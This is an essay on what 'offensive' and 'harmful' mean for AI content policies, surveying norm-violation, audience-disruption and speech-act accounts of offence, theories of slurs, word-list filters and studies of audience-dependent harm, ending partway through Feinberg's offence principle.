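# Defining Offensive and Harmful AI Output: Theories of Offence and Speech Harm

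## The question and the distinctions it needs

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. The companies that build these models use a written content policy to set out what the models may and may not produce. Much of the drafting depends on the words "offensive" and "harmful". Philosophers, lawyers and linguists were arguing about both words long before chatbots existed, and had not settled the meaning of either. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field for the AI company DeepMind in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* and found no agreed definition of "toxic" speech, with proposals ranging from profanity to incitement.

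The words "offensive" and "harmful" also raise a problem of timing. They seem to describe an output's effect on a reader, such as a joke offending someone or advice harming them, but developers apply a content policy before anyone has read the output. Engineers train the model to avoid certain text, and filters block some of what it still produces. Both depend on raters, whom a developer pays or asks to label text as offensive, harmful or acceptable. If the words do describe effects on readers, developers must classify outputs before the facts exist that would show whether they classified them correctly.

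Five cases, numbered so that the same examples can test every theory, show where the difficulty lies.

1. A user asks about a court case, and the model's explanation quotes the slur at the centre of it.
2. A user asks for an ethnic joke. The model writes one, the user reads it, and nobody else ever does.
3. A user asks for help with something ordinary and gets a useful answer that contains a demeaning remark about a group. Nobody asked for the remark.
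4. The model writes an accurate low-calorie diet plan, and the plan reaches a reader with an eating disorder.
5. The model writes satirical verse about a religious figure. Readers in one country find it mild; readers in another find it a grave insult.

Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which the language models of the time produced toxic text after innocuous prompts, so the third is less contrived than it may look. The fifth resembles a court case, though the case concerns a person's remarks rather than a model's output. In September 2026 a Delhi court told police to register a case over a social media user's remarks about Hindu religious figures, according to Hindustan Times' *Register case over ‘derogatory references’ to Hindu figures* (2026). This was an order to investigate, not a verdict. The police had reported no evidence of a deliberate attempt to incite communal disharmony,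 but that report concerned intention and left open whether anyone took offence or had reason to.

### Three senses of "offensive"

Offence is the state of a person who takes something to be an affront or a breach of a norm. The word also means the act that causes this state, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion. A person can be offended without being hurt. In a lecture described in Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended?* (2024), the political philosopher Emily McTernan argued that people who take offence are protecting their status and enforcing social norms, and that this is not a sign of vulnerability.

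Calling an utterance offensive, then, can relate it to this state in more than one way. In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, Bolinger separates three claims: that a hearer took offence; that the utterance warranted offence, meaning that offence would be morally justified; and that it was rational for a hearer to take offence given their evidence. An utterance can warrant offence but cause none, because nobody heard it or because those who did share the speaker's contempt. Offence can also be rational without being warranted. In Bolinger's example, a speaker uses a slur without knowing what it means. The people it describes can reasonably take offence, although the speaker did nothing to deserve it.

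Case 5 gets a different answer depending on whether the question is about actual, warranted or rational offence. Actual offence depends on how readers react, so the verse is offensive in the second country and hardly at all in the first. Counting offended readers cannot establish whether their offence is warranted. Bolinger recognises three grounds for warranted offence: the speaker's intention to offend, the breach of a taboo, and an association with abhorrent attitudes or practices, as with a swastika. Suppose that a literature student asked for the verse as an exercise in an old comic style, and that it echoes no history of persecution. Only the broken taboo remains, and Bolinger holds that this alone warrants fairly shallow offence, so the grave reaction would exceed what is warranted. A believer who thinks blasphemy is a serious wrong will disagree, but that is a moral dispute, which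 a survey of readers would not settle. Rational offence depends on what each reader knows. Someone who sees the verse in a screenshot, with the student's request cropped out, may have good reason to think that its source meant to humiliate believers, while the student has no such reason.

Bolinger's account of quotation applies to case 1. Direct quotation usually protects the person quoting, because people blame whoever first said the word. Readers also do not normally object to a dictionary for listing a slur. Bolinger argues that Merriam-Webster was attacked in 1998 because its definition appeared to endorse the word, and the critic Bolinger quotes wanted the entry to label the word as derogatory, not to remove it. For a few of the most potent slurs, however, audiences object even to direct quotation if the speaker could have avoided the word. Indirect report gives almost no protection.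 If a model paraphrases the manager in a harassment case as having said he would fire all the such-and-suches, with the slur included and no quotation marks, the model appears to be using the word as its own. A filter that searches for the slur will therefore block acceptable direct quotation in case 1, while an exemption for all reported speech will also allow the unacceptable paraphrase.

The meaning of "offensive" also varies between English-speaking countries. In *The metalinguistics of offence in (British) English*, Culpeper and Haugh (2020) define the word from how people use it rather than from their own intuitions. They examined which words occur with "offensive" in particular grammatical positions in the Oxford English Corpus, which contains more than two billion words drawn largely from the web between 2000 and 2006. In the British part (about 502 million words), the adverb most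 strongly associated with "offensive" was "racially", and the noun most strongly associated with "offensive to" was "Muslims". The associated verbs expressed private judgement, such as "find", "deem" and "consider". Their British definition therefore treats offensiveness as a subjective judgement that some behaviour, typically speech, is insulting, abusive or hurtful, especially to religious groups, ethnic groups or particular individuals, and that it is inappropriate, rude or morally wrong. Their Australian definition keeps only the last part, that the behaviour is inappropriate, rude or morally wrong. The racial and religious associations did not appear in the Australian data, and "insulting" and "abusive" were less prominent.

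The evidence for this contrast is limited. The Australian part of the corpus held about 89 million words, less than a fifth of the British part. The British texts contained 47 instances of "offensive to Muslims" or similar phrases. At the same rate, the Australian texts would have contained about eight, which is little evidence for finding a pattern or ruling one out. Culpeper and Haugh themselves call for a larger Australian corpus, and they caution that written web text from the early 2000s may not match speech or later usage. Still, if two closely related varieties of one language may differ this much, a developer who asks raters to judge what is "offensive" without defining the word cannot assume that they are all applying the same standard.

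### Words, acts and effects

A policy writer must also decide which part of an utterance a rule is about. The standard vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) treats it as nearly canonical. In an example from Harris and McKinney's *Speech-Act Theory*, someone says to a driver, "You can't park your car there." The locution is the sentence with its meaning. The illocution is the act the speaker performs in saying it, which might be describing a bylaw or giving an order; the words alone do not determine which. The perlocution is what the speaker brings about by saying it, perhaps annoying the driver and getting the car moved.

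Austin offers a rough test for telling the last two apart. People can warn or argue by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but they can't alarm someone by saying "I alarm you that". "I offend you that" fails in the same way, which suggests that offending someone, in the sense of actual offence, is a perlocution. Austin also notes that perlocutionary effects can be unintended, that intended effects may not occur, and that almost any utterance can have almost any effect if the circumstances are special enough. A content policy that banned every output that might offend somebody would therefore forbid almost every output. To be usable, a rule about effects needs a reference audience, the real or imagined group whose reaction it takes as its standard, and some idea of how likely or severe the reaction must be.

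Rules about locutions avoid all this, since a banned word is on the page before anyone reads it, but they handle case 1 badly. Rules about illocutions seem a promising middle course. Austin observes that one can establish whether a person was arguing without asking whether anyone was convinced. Similarly, one might establish that an output demeans a group without waiting for a member of the group to read it. This assumes that a model's output performs illocutions, which is open to doubt.

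### Harm and its dependence on the audience

Harm is a setback to a person's interests relative to a stated baseline, such as how the person would have fared without the output. Output can harm people without offending them, as in case 4, where the reader may be grateful for the diet plan that makes an illness worse. It can also offend without harming, as in case 5, where a reader indignant at the verse may be no worse off for it.

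Harm is audience-dependent when the same words harm some recipients but not others, or harm some more than others. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure this variation. They put questions about health and money to three leading models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a fourth model score the answers for safety on a seven-point scale. The fourth model scored each answer twice, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles. The score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and held steady or rose slightly for users with low vulnerability.

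The size of the drop is not very reliable, because nobody checked the scores against those of human experts, and a profile full of debts or illnesses gives the judge an obvious cue to mark the answer down. The direction is more believable, and it is what Kempermann and colleagues emphasize. They also tested an easy remedy, letting users describe themselves. When the question included up to five facts about the user, the models' new answers scored almost 4 for the most vulnerable group, still about a point below the score the judge gave without any information about the user.

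Some evidence on case 4 comes from *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), in which a clinician who specialises in eating disorders reviewed 268 exchanges about food. The clinician marked as unsafe up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests, such as asking for a suggestion of what to eat that day. In risky contexts the figure reached 68.2%. Only one clinician, who was also a co-author, reviewed the replies, and they came from three small open-weight models from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to the best current systems. Still, a specialist did find danger in replies to requests that gave no sign of it.

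A single rule for all readers will be too strict for many of them or too lax for a few, but a model cannot always rely on users to say who they are. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three open-weight models, with and without a short biography of the user. Explicit signs of an eating disorder in the biography raised the safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Unlike in Kempermann and colleagues' first experiment, the answers themselves changed, becoming more careful. However, many people with eating disorders do not see themselves as ill and will not disclose the disorder. Without any biography, high-risk answers were about twice as common, even though the questions were often full of the forum's jargon. Wang and colleagues also argue against refusing everyone, because this treats ordinary concerns about food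 as symptoms and denies most users advice that they could safely use.

Offence varies similarly with the audience, and a developer might again consider adjusting the standard to the user. Weidinger and colleagues discuss a classifier whose output would depend on the user's expressed social identity, but warn that it would raise its own stereotyping and privacy problems.

### Four accounts

Theorists disagree about what offence or harm consists in, and their views fall into four accounts. On the norm-violation account, to take offence is to judge that an act breaks a norm one endorses. The philosopher Chang Liu, who defends a theory of this kind, adds that offence needs no victim, so a stranger who learned of the private joke in case 2 could take offence without doing so on anyone's behalf. On the audience-disruption account, output is offensive because it causes an unwelcome state or interruption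 in those who receive it. The best-known similar view is Joel Feinberg's, which Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, summarises as the claim that being offended can impair a person's liberty much as a nuisance does. On the audience-disruption account, the joke is not offensive if the only person who received it enjoyed it.

The other two accounts concern harm. According to the first, speech is harmful when it damages somebody's interests, whatever anyone feels about it. Case 4 is the natural example. According to the second, some speech is itself a harmful act, in the way that an order or a verdict is an act. On this account, the demeaning remark in case 3 would wrong the group it ranks as inferior even if every reader skipped it.

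## Offence as the violation of a norm

The central claim of Liu's *Toward a Theory of Offense* (2021) is that to take offence at something is, at least in part, to judge that it breaks a norm. The theory is about the kind of offence people can argue over. English speakers call both smells and remarks offensive, but Liu treats the word as ambiguous, and observes that the Chinese *mao fan* and the German *Beleidigung* apply to remarks but not to smells. People often tell each other that they should or should not have taken offence at a remark, but they don't argue with someone who dislikes the smell of rotten fruit.

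A norm here is a possible rule for conduct, such as "do not use racist language". No society need actually follow it, so someone living under a patriarchy can endorse a norm of gender equality. Liu states two conditions. A person *p* takes offence at another person's act *A* only if

1. *p* endorses some norm *M*, and
2. *p* judges that *A* violates *M*.

Offence is therefore a relation between a person, an act and a norm. The norm is needed to explain why people can take offence at acts that show them no disrespect. In an incident from Liu's own life, a drunken white student asked for Liu's name, heard a Chinese one, and replied with a bow and a greeting in Japanese. A white friend who hears the story later can also take offence, although the student has never met him and showed him no disrespect, because he shares Liu's norm of racial equality and the judgement that the greeting broke it.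 A simpler theory, in which people take offence when they feel that an act disrespects them, would explain Liu's offence but not the friend's.

Offence does not need a victim, because it responds to an attack on a norm. Liu's example is a coffee lover who takes offence when somebody else drinks coffee with too much milk and sugar. The coffee lover does not have to drink it, and the other person enjoys it. Liu uses the example to distinguish offence from anger, which on this view always involves damage to someone. A nesting goose that chases an intruder is plausibly angry, but it would be odd to call it offended, because it is unclear whether geese endorse norms.

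The second condition concerns a judgement, which can be wrong. For example, someone offers a Chinese friend a lift by asking "Do you have a car?", and the friend takes this to imply that Chinese people are too poor to own one. The friend is really offended, although nobody broke the norm. Liu also considers whether a weakly held norm must be grossly violated before people take offence, which would explain why some people laugh at jokes they consider objectionable. Another possible refinement is that the offender must be capable of following norms, since people do not usually take offence at a barking dog even though it breaks the etiquette of keeping quiet. Whether a language model is capable of following norms is a separate question.

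Endorsing a norm and judging that someone has broken it are necessary for taking offence but not sufficient, as one of Liu's own thought experiments shows. Liu imagines a world with as much hate speech as ours, where people regard it as they regard mistakes in mathematics, as wrong but nothing to get emotional about. These people meet both conditions but take no offence. Likewise, when a rater calmly marks a text as breaking a rule, the mark records a judgement about a norm but doesn't show that the rater was offended.

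### How an utterance breaks a norm

Liu distinguishes three modes of offence, using bullying as the example. Offence is direct when the act itself breaks the norm, as bullying breaks a norm against bullying. It is communicative when the act conveys a message that breaks the norm. A bystander's laughter, for example, suggests that bullying is fun, even though the bystander has not bullied anyone. Offence is consequential when the act has effects that break a norm. A friend who kindly asks the victim about the experience may revive the trauma, and so break a norm against retraumatising victims.

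In a footnote, Liu remarks that these modes mirror Austin's locution, illocution and perlocution. The parallel needs some care because offending someone is itself a perlocution, whatever provoked it. The modes classify what breaks the norm. A reader may object to the words on the page, to what the writer conveyed by them, or to their effect on somebody. The match is loosest for communicative offence, since laughter can convey approval without being the same kind of act as ordering or promising. Still, the division is useful for drafting a content policy, because a reader who objects to a certain word wants a different rule from one who objects to contempt for a group, even if both call the output offensive.

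Whether "I didn't mean it" is a good excuse also depends on the mode. If the bystander laughed only because someone was tickling him, he sent no message about bullying, and Liu counts this as a good excuse. The plea does not excuse direct offence or the friend's question, which hurts the victim whatever the friend intended.

### Fitting offence and apt offence

Liu distinguishes fitting offence from apt offence. When a white supremacist takes offence at progress towards racial justice, his offence is fitting because he accurately judges that the progress violates a racist norm he endorses. Liu denies that it is apt. Offence is apt only when there is a good reason for it that lies in the act. Someone who earned a hundred dollars each time they took offence would have a reason to take it often, but the reason would not lie in the act.

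Apt offence is close to what Bolinger calls warranted offence, but the two philosophers differ over a speaker who unknowingly uses a slur. Bolinger considers the offence rational but unwarranted, while Liu can call it apt because using the word breaks a norm whatever the speaker knew.

Liu separates apt offence from the supremacist's by requiring the norm to be universalizable, meaning that both the offender and the offended person can have reasons to accept it, whether or not they do. Racial equality meets this requirement because race has no bearing on a person's worth, and the offender would not want to live in a society that discriminated against him. Coffee purism does not meet it, because it is a matter of taste and gives other people no reason to stop adding milk to their coffee.

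Religious norms are a harder case. Suppose a host serves a guest food that the guest's religion forbids. The guest's offence seems apt, yet non-believers have no reason to accept the prohibition. Liu replies that a universalizable norm can be about norms that are not universalizable. Everyone, including the host, has a reason to accept that hosts should not serve guests food that is against the guests' religion.

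This supports the guest's complaint, but it may support too many others. The white supremacist can also appeal to a norm about norms, for instance that nobody should flout other people's deepest convictions. Liu needs a limit that excludes his complaint, and the food case suggests one. The host has made the guest choose between breaking her own rule and refusing hospitality. A norm against forcing that choice protects people's control over their own conduct, which everyone has a reason to want. But a norm against flouting other people's convictions would give each person a say over how everyone else behaves, and it is hard to see why someone who does not share those convictions should accept that.

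Offence can be apt even when the offending act was not wrong. Liu imagines protesters from a marginalised group swearing at white supremacists. Offence at the obscenity may be apt, since nobody should have to put up with it, but the protesters may still have done nothing wrong, because the insult can hardly damage people in a dominant position. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a model must not write something just because readers would be right to take offence at it.

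### Norms or standing

Emily McTernan's account starts from the person who takes offence rather than from the norm. *On Giving and Taking Offence* (McTernan, 2024) divides the reaction into three parts: perceiving an affront to one's own standing, feeling estranged, often only for a moment, and tending to withdraw. Standing here depends on whether others accept or reject the way a person presents themselves, so it is not a fixed rank. A lecture reported in the Harvard Gazette opened with the example of a professor who joked at a conference of science journalists about his "trouble with girls", saying that they fall in love and that they cry when he criticises them. On McTernan's view, a woman who took offence at the joke was resisting an attack on her standing.

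McTernan and Liu disagree most sharply about people who take offence at a slight to a group they have no connection with. Bennett (2024), in *Should I get angry*, quotes a passage from McTernan's book that describes such people as "mistaken in the object" of their offence. They should instead feel an emotion such as indignation, which McTernan classes as a kind of anger. Liu considers the white friend's offence at the Japanese greeting perfectly ordinary.

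Bennett doubts that McTernan has shown when offence is a better response than anger. Her description of standing up for oneself remains plausible if "offence" is replaced with "anger". McTernan argues that anger involves attacking while offence involves withdrawing, that anger would be out of proportion to minor slights, and that anger demands more of the person who feels it. Bennett answers that mild irritation is proportionate to a minor slight, and is closer to anger than to withdrawal. Offence can also lead to confrontation, as when a man in a pub thinks a stranger has been staring at him, takes offence and squares up to the stranger. The fact that offence demands less makes it more convenient, but does not show that the situation merits it.

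Bennett then outlines a repair to McTernan's account, in which withdrawal could be the fitting response to a fellow member of a community who has violated its basic terms, because withholding the usual signs of respect symbolises what the person has done. But the basic terms of a community are norms, so the repair brings McTernan's account much closer to Liu's.

Liu's account is more useful for a content policy because people far from the original conversation react to model output, often through screenshots, and the account does not require treating most of them as mistaken. McTernan's better explains the special force of an insult to oneself or one's own group, and it draws attention to power. McTernan told the Harvard audience that an eminent professor can signal offence with a raised eyebrow, while a student may have to signal it more forcefully. If that is right, complaint counts reflect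 complainants' confidence and position as well as the offence they feel.

The two accounts also differ on excuses. Liu accepts "I didn't mean to" from the bystander whose laughter had nothing to do with the bullying. McTernan thinks the same excuse makes matters worse when it comes from someone who has told an offensive joke, because it shifts the blame onto the listener and shows that the joker has not understood the affront. Both can be right, because the joke conveyed an affront and the bystander's laughter did not.

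### Two tests for theories of slurs

Slurs are a hard case for the norm-violation account. Hardly anyone doubts that they offend, but philosophers disagree about which norm a speaker breaks by using one. It might be a norm against saying the word, or a norm against despising the people it refers to. Speakers usually break both at once, so only unusual cases distinguish the two.

Liu (2021), in *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs*, gives two examples in which derogation and offence occur separately. In the first, a police officer lost his job for calling Carl Crawford, a Black baseball player for the Boston Red Sox, "Monday". The word was a covert slur for African Americans in Boston slang, and a hearer who did not know this would have noticed only an odd nickname. Liu argues that the word derogates without offending in this case. In the second, Laurie Sheck, who taught creative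 writing at the New School in New York, asked a class why the title of a documentary about the writer James Baldwin had replaced the slur in Baldwin's original sentence with a milder word. Sheck said the slur when asking the question, and a student took offence and protested, although Sheck had derogated nobody.

In Liu's explanation, derogating is an illocution, an act performed in speaking, while offending is a perlocution, an effect on the hearer. To derogate a group is to enforce a norm that ranks its members as inferior. Someone who only quotes a derogatory word does not perform that act, just as someone who mentions the phrase "I promise" has promised nothing, but quoting the word does not remove its effect on those who hear it.

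The "Monday" case is a less clear example than Liu suggests, since the officer did lose his job once people learned what the word meant. *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem* (Jeshion, 2025) gives a clearer one. Two homophobic friends, alone with a man who barely understands English, call him by a slur he has never heard. He will never meet anyone else who knows it. They have derogated him, but nobody will ever take offence. One can still say, with Bolinger, that the remark warrants offence, but the example concerns whether anyone actually takes it. Liu's general theory gives the right answer to that question, because a man who does not understand the word cannot judge that it breaks a norm.

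### Four explanations of the offence

The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed in 2013 that slurs offend because people have prohibited them. Saying a slur breaks the prohibition, even inside quotation marks, so the student's reaction to Sheck is what one would expect. This is the simplest form of the norm-violation account, in which the norm is about a word. It does not explain how "Monday" derogates, since nobody has prohibited the word. Liu points out that it also gets the targets of derogation wrong, because a slur for Chinese people derogates only Chinese people but can offend anyone who upholds the ban.

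Lepore has since abandoned the idea, objecting in *Inflammatory Language* (2024) that people prohibit slurs because they are offensive, not the other way round. Broken prohibitions also do not all offend in the same way. People once avoided naming the devil for fear of summoning him, but the name did not become a slur. The Russian Empire banned Polish and Ukrainian in the nineteenth century, and Lepore holds that nobody took offence when speakers broke the ban. Liu's general theory can explain some of this, since breaking a ban offends only those who endorse it, and many people obey bans they do not endorse. It does not explain why breaking the ban on a slur offends in such a distinctive way.

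Another explanation is that slurs offend because of what they bring to mind. On the word-association view, which Jeshion traces to earlier work by Lepore and Matthew Stone, hearing a slur triggers negative associations, even when the slur is in quotation marks. Liu's paper on slurs similarly explains their offensiveness through automatic inferences to stereotypes. The explanation extends to words that are not slurs: many Argentinians object to the name "Falklands", which recalls a military defeat but derogates nobody. However, it is hard to reconcile with Liu's general theory, on which offence requires the hearer to judge that someone has done wrong. Associations may prompt that judgement, but a stereotype can also come to mind without it.

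Bolinger focuses instead on the speaker's choice of words. Suppose a language has two expressions for the same group, α and β, and its speakers commonly know that α is associated with contempt for the group while β is not. A speaker who knows this and freely chooses α over β signals that she shares the contempt, whether or not she means to. Similarly, a man who refers to his mother as "my old lady" in polite company signals disrespect even if he intends none. The signal is stronger the less often people without the attitude use the word, and the offence it warrants grows with the severity of the attitude. The choice doesn't send this signal if the speaker is unaware of the association or the situation leaves her no suitable alternative.

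Quotation fits this pattern. A speaker mentioning a slur can often choose between the word itself, a description such as "a racial slur", and a set phrase such as "the N-word". Choosing the word itself in a sensitive setting signals something milder than contempt, perhaps insensitivity or a taste for shocking people. Sheck had almost no such choice, because the question was about the difference between two particular words. "Monday" also fits the pattern, since people who know the code receive the signal and others hear only the name of a day.

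Bolinger tests the idea on two films. *42*, about the baseball player Jackie Robinson, uses the N-word 46 times, 30 of them in a scene that re-creates the heckling he endured, and aroused little controversy. *Django Unchained*, which uses it 110 times in the comic style of a spaghetti western, aroused much more. Bolinger argues that a work of art can use a slur inoffensively only if the work needs the slur and has a good enough purpose, which predicts this difference. The films differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, as Bolinger partly acknowledges. Still, need and purpose are sensible things to consider when a slur is quoted, too.

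Words that merely sound like slurs raise a further difficulty. In 1999 a white aide to the mayor of Washington used a word for "stingy" that resembles the N-word but is unrelated to it, and a Black colleague complained. In 2020 students at the University of Southern California objected when a professor pronounced a common Mandarin filler word with a similar sound. Lepore and Una Stojnić conclude that the offence comes from a slur's standard articulation, meaning its familiar sound or spelling, rather than from its meaning or the word itself. This explains why quoting a slur can still offend, since nobody can quote a word aloud without articulating it. It also explains why asterisks help, because they let a reader identify the word without seeing its usual spelling. Lepore adds an example from written Chinese, in which the name of an ethnic group is offensive or inoffensive depending on whether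 the character contains a "beast" or a "person" component, although the pronunciation is the same.

Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, uses the coded racist word "Monday" as a counterexample to this account. "Monday" neither sounds nor looks like the N-word, so its racist force cannot come from a resemblance. Conversely, several ordinary English words sound like a slur for Chinese people but offend nobody. If Lepore and Stojnić reply that a sound's whole social role matters, they can no longer use their best example, the Mandarin filler word that sounds like the N-word, because the two words have almost no social role in common.

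Hom holds that slurs have derogatory meanings. The most striking evidence is a 1963 interview in which Baldwin said he was not what a slur for African Americans called him. Liu and Jeshion hold that the slur applies truly to every African American, which would make Baldwin's sentence false. Defenders of their position can answer that he was rejecting the word, as someone might say "I'm not cold, I'm freezing". Hom finds this strained and argues that the same explanation fails for other sentences, including one from the same interview.

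Jeshion replies that Lepore and Stojnić assume a single mechanism must explain every case, an objection that does not depend on who is right about meaning. Jeshion lists several mechanisms: the speaker expresses contempt, the word brings stereotypes to mind, it compounds a history of oppression, and it breaks a prohibition. Complaints about sound-alikes are very rare except with the N-word, and any act that resembles a regularly offensive one will sometimes offend. A theory that can always add another mechanism is hard to refute, and Jeshion concedes that there must be limits but does not settle them. Even so, this pluralism can account for both "Monday" and Sheck's question, and it is compatible with Liu's modes. Liu considers the prohibition account correct about direct offence and Bolinger correct about communicative offence. If distress at an innocent sound persists after someone has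 explained the mistake, it can count as consequential offence.

### What a word list can catch

A word list detects articulations, regardless of what its author wants to prevent, so it is best suited to direct offence at a prohibited word. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, describes WordFilter, a list of about seventy terms that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated Twitter accounts. WordFilter rejects any text that contains a listed term, even inside another word, and so blocks "snigger", "homology" and "Scunthorpe". Kazemi accepted this because a program that can generate endless text loses little by discarding some. He left ordinary swear words off the list because he wanted to prevent hate speech rather than vulgarity, so WordFilter would allow a sentence that applied one of those words to an entire ethnic group.

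Longer lists of banned words still reject harmless words and miss offensive sentences. In 2015 pranksters tricked Coca-Cola's automated account into posting passages from *Mein Kampf*. The next year, the company used an extensive filter when it invited the public to add cheerful captions to its animations. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the filter and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco", presumably because someone might build an insult out of them. Veale's own book-recommending program, meanwhile, posted that it had only become "as emotional as a woman" after reading *Hamlet*, a sentence with no words that a plausible list would block.

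Diligence alone cannot solve this problem. A developer who added "Monday" to a list would block timetables, but one who left it off would miss its use as a slur. A list can also block text that only quotes a slur, as in case 1. Replacing each slur with a neutral term is not safe either, because it would turn Baldwin's sentence into a denial that he was African American.

A filter has to take into account what the writer is doing with the word, and language models can do this. In early 2023 ChatGPT identified the stereotype in Veale's *Hamlet* example, and much stronger models now exist. The fair way to test a model as a filter is to use matched pairs, such as the same slur in a judge's ruling and in a threat, or "Monday" as a day and as a code word. A model could score well on obvious abuse and still fail on every such pair.

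### A quotation, a remark and a satire

In case 1, where the model quotes a slur to explain a court case, the output conveys no contempt, so any apt offence must be direct or consequential. Bolinger's question is whether the model had a reasonable alternative, and often it did. An asterisked spelling identifies the word and, if Lepore is right, makes it much less offensive, so the full spelling is harder to excuse as unavoidable. If the ruling depends on the exact form of the word, the model should print it once and afterwards write "the slur". Hom adds a reason to watch how the conversation continues. Some speakers enjoy uttering a slur under cover of a respectable purpose, which Hom calls linguistic ventriloquism. A user who keeps asking for quotations may want the word more than the explanation.

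Philosophers who study slurs quote them for the same scholarly purpose and to much the same readers, but they have not agreed on a norm for doing so. Bolinger prints slurs in full but tries to limit their number. Liu uses asterisks, Hom writes "the N-word", and Lepore borrows "mudblood" from the Harry Potter novels. Jeshion puts real slurs back into Lepore and Stojnić's examples, arguing that invented ones lead to mistaken judgements about which sentences sound natural.

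In Case 3, a useful answer contains a demeaning remark, which can offend without including a slur. Anyone who endorses equality can take offence at it, and if any norm is universalizable, this one is. McTernan would reserve offence for members of the demeaned group and those close to them, and say that everyone else should feel indignation instead. Intention is a difficulty for Liu, because communicative offence is less apt when nobody meant to convey the message, and it is debatable whether a language model means anything. Direct offence avoids this difficulty if the norm forbids producing demeaning remarks and not merely intending them, so a developer would do well to write the rule that way.

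Offence at the verse in case 5 is fitting for any reader who endorses a norm against mocking the religious figure, but whether it is apt depends on how the norm is stated. "Do not mock this figure" gives non-believers no reason to comply. "Do not mock what others hold sacred" looks more like the norm that protected the dinner guest, but the verse shows believers someone else breaking their rule rather than making them break it themselves. If the limit suggested by the food case is right, Liu's reply does not extend to the verse, though it might extend to a program that inserted the verse into a believer's prayers.

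### Whose norm counts

Liu's theory is open to the complaint that it does not settle whose norm counts. The supremacist and the civil rights activist both satisfy the two conditions, so the theory relies on universalizability to separate them. But people disagree about what everyone has reason to do. The coffee purist believes that everyone has reason to drink coffee black, and Liu simply says that the purist is mistaken. A believer will say that everyone has reason to honour the religious figure, and no neutral procedure shows that the believer is making the same mistake. Two norms can also both be universalizable and still conflict, since most people have reason to want both respect for what they love and the freedom to ridicule what they think false.

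Liu's best reply is that we should not expect a theory of offence to settle moral questions, and that separating the judgements involved is useful in itself. For example, Veale asked ChatGPT how offensive a joke about the Irish famine was, and it rated the joke 8 or 9 out of 10. Veale, who is Irish, found the joke funny. He agreed with the model about what the joke alluded to and respected its reasoning, but did not accept its rating. A model that was better at interpreting jokes would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the norm and how much weight to give it.

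When a policy forbids "offensive" output without stating a norm, each rater and each filtering model has to supply one. A developer can avoid this by writing the norm down, for example "do not rank people by ethnicity", and asking raters only whether an output violates it. Raters will still disagree about some outputs, but not because they are applying different norms. The developer will have to defend its choice of norm to people who do not share it.

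## Offence as disruption of an audience

On the audience-disruption account, whether an output is offensive depends on what it does to the people who receive it. A developer might prefer this account to avoid defending a norm to people who reject it. The fullest theory of this kind is in *Offense to Others*, the second volume of Joel Feinberg's *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988). Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, asked whether a liberal state may ever forbid conduct that offends people without harming them. He was writing about criminal law, so a developer has to adapt his answer before applying it to a chatbot.

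Feinberg uses "offence" much more broadly than Liu does. A passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) lists disgust, shocked sensibilities, irritation, embarrassment, shame and boredom among the offended states. They have little in common except that everybody dislikes them and they are not painful. In Feinberg's stricter sense, which Cohen-Almagor (2020) summarises in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, a person is offended when they suffer a disliked state, blame it on somebody's wrongful conduct, and resent that person for it. The word "wrongful" adds little, however, because Feinberg finds a wrong wherever someone causes such a state without justification or excuse, as Simester and von Hirsch (2002) point out in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*. Liu considers Feinberg's concept too broad in some respects and too narrow in others.

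On Simpson's reading, the common feature of these states is that they capture attention. Someone who has to stay near the cause cannot help dwelling on it. Feinberg therefore compares offence to a nuisance such as a rancid smell or a piercing noise, which may damage nobody's interests but still limits people's liberty by interrupting their work or leisure. The comparison also means that, unlike harm, offence cannot go unnoticed by the person who suffers it. Feinberg's theory is thus about whether people are actually offended, not whether their offence is warranted.

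### A ride on the bus

Feinberg's main argument is a thought experiment. The reader imagines riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers do unpleasant but harmless things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) reproduces the 31 stories, which Feinberg sorts into six groups: affronts to the senses; disgust; shocks to moral, religious or patriotic feeling; shame and embarrassment; annoyance and boredom; and fear, humiliation and anger. In one story a passenger scratches his fingernails across a slate, in another mourners break open a coffin and hammer the face of the corpse, and in a third a friendly passenger will not stop talking.

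A few of the stories resemble the joke in case 2 and the verse in case 5. In one, a young man wears a T-shirt with a cartoon of the crucifixion captioned "Hang in there, baby!" In another, the reader is a devout Catholic, and a passenger carries a banner with an abusive caricature of the Pope. In a variant, the banner shows an insulting ethnic stereotype.

As Brubaker explains in a review also titled *Offense to Others*, Feinberg tries to show readers that denying his conclusion would conflict with convictions they already hold, instead of deriving that conclusion from an axiom. Most readers will think the law may stop at least one of these passengers, though none has harmed anyone.

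The setting matters to this result. A passenger can avoid the show only by getting off the bus and missing the appointment. Many readers who would want the law to stop a couple having sex in the next seat would not care what the couple did at home. The stories therefore support a claim to protection from conduct people cannot escape much more strongly than they support a ban on the conduct itself. They also leave unclear whether the milder cases belong with the extreme ones. Simpson concedes that a single principle may not suit states as different as nausea and religious outrage.

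### The principle and the balancing test

Feinberg's offence principle is that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably prevent serious offence to people other than the actor, and if no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, so Feinberg adds a balancing test adapted from nuisance law.

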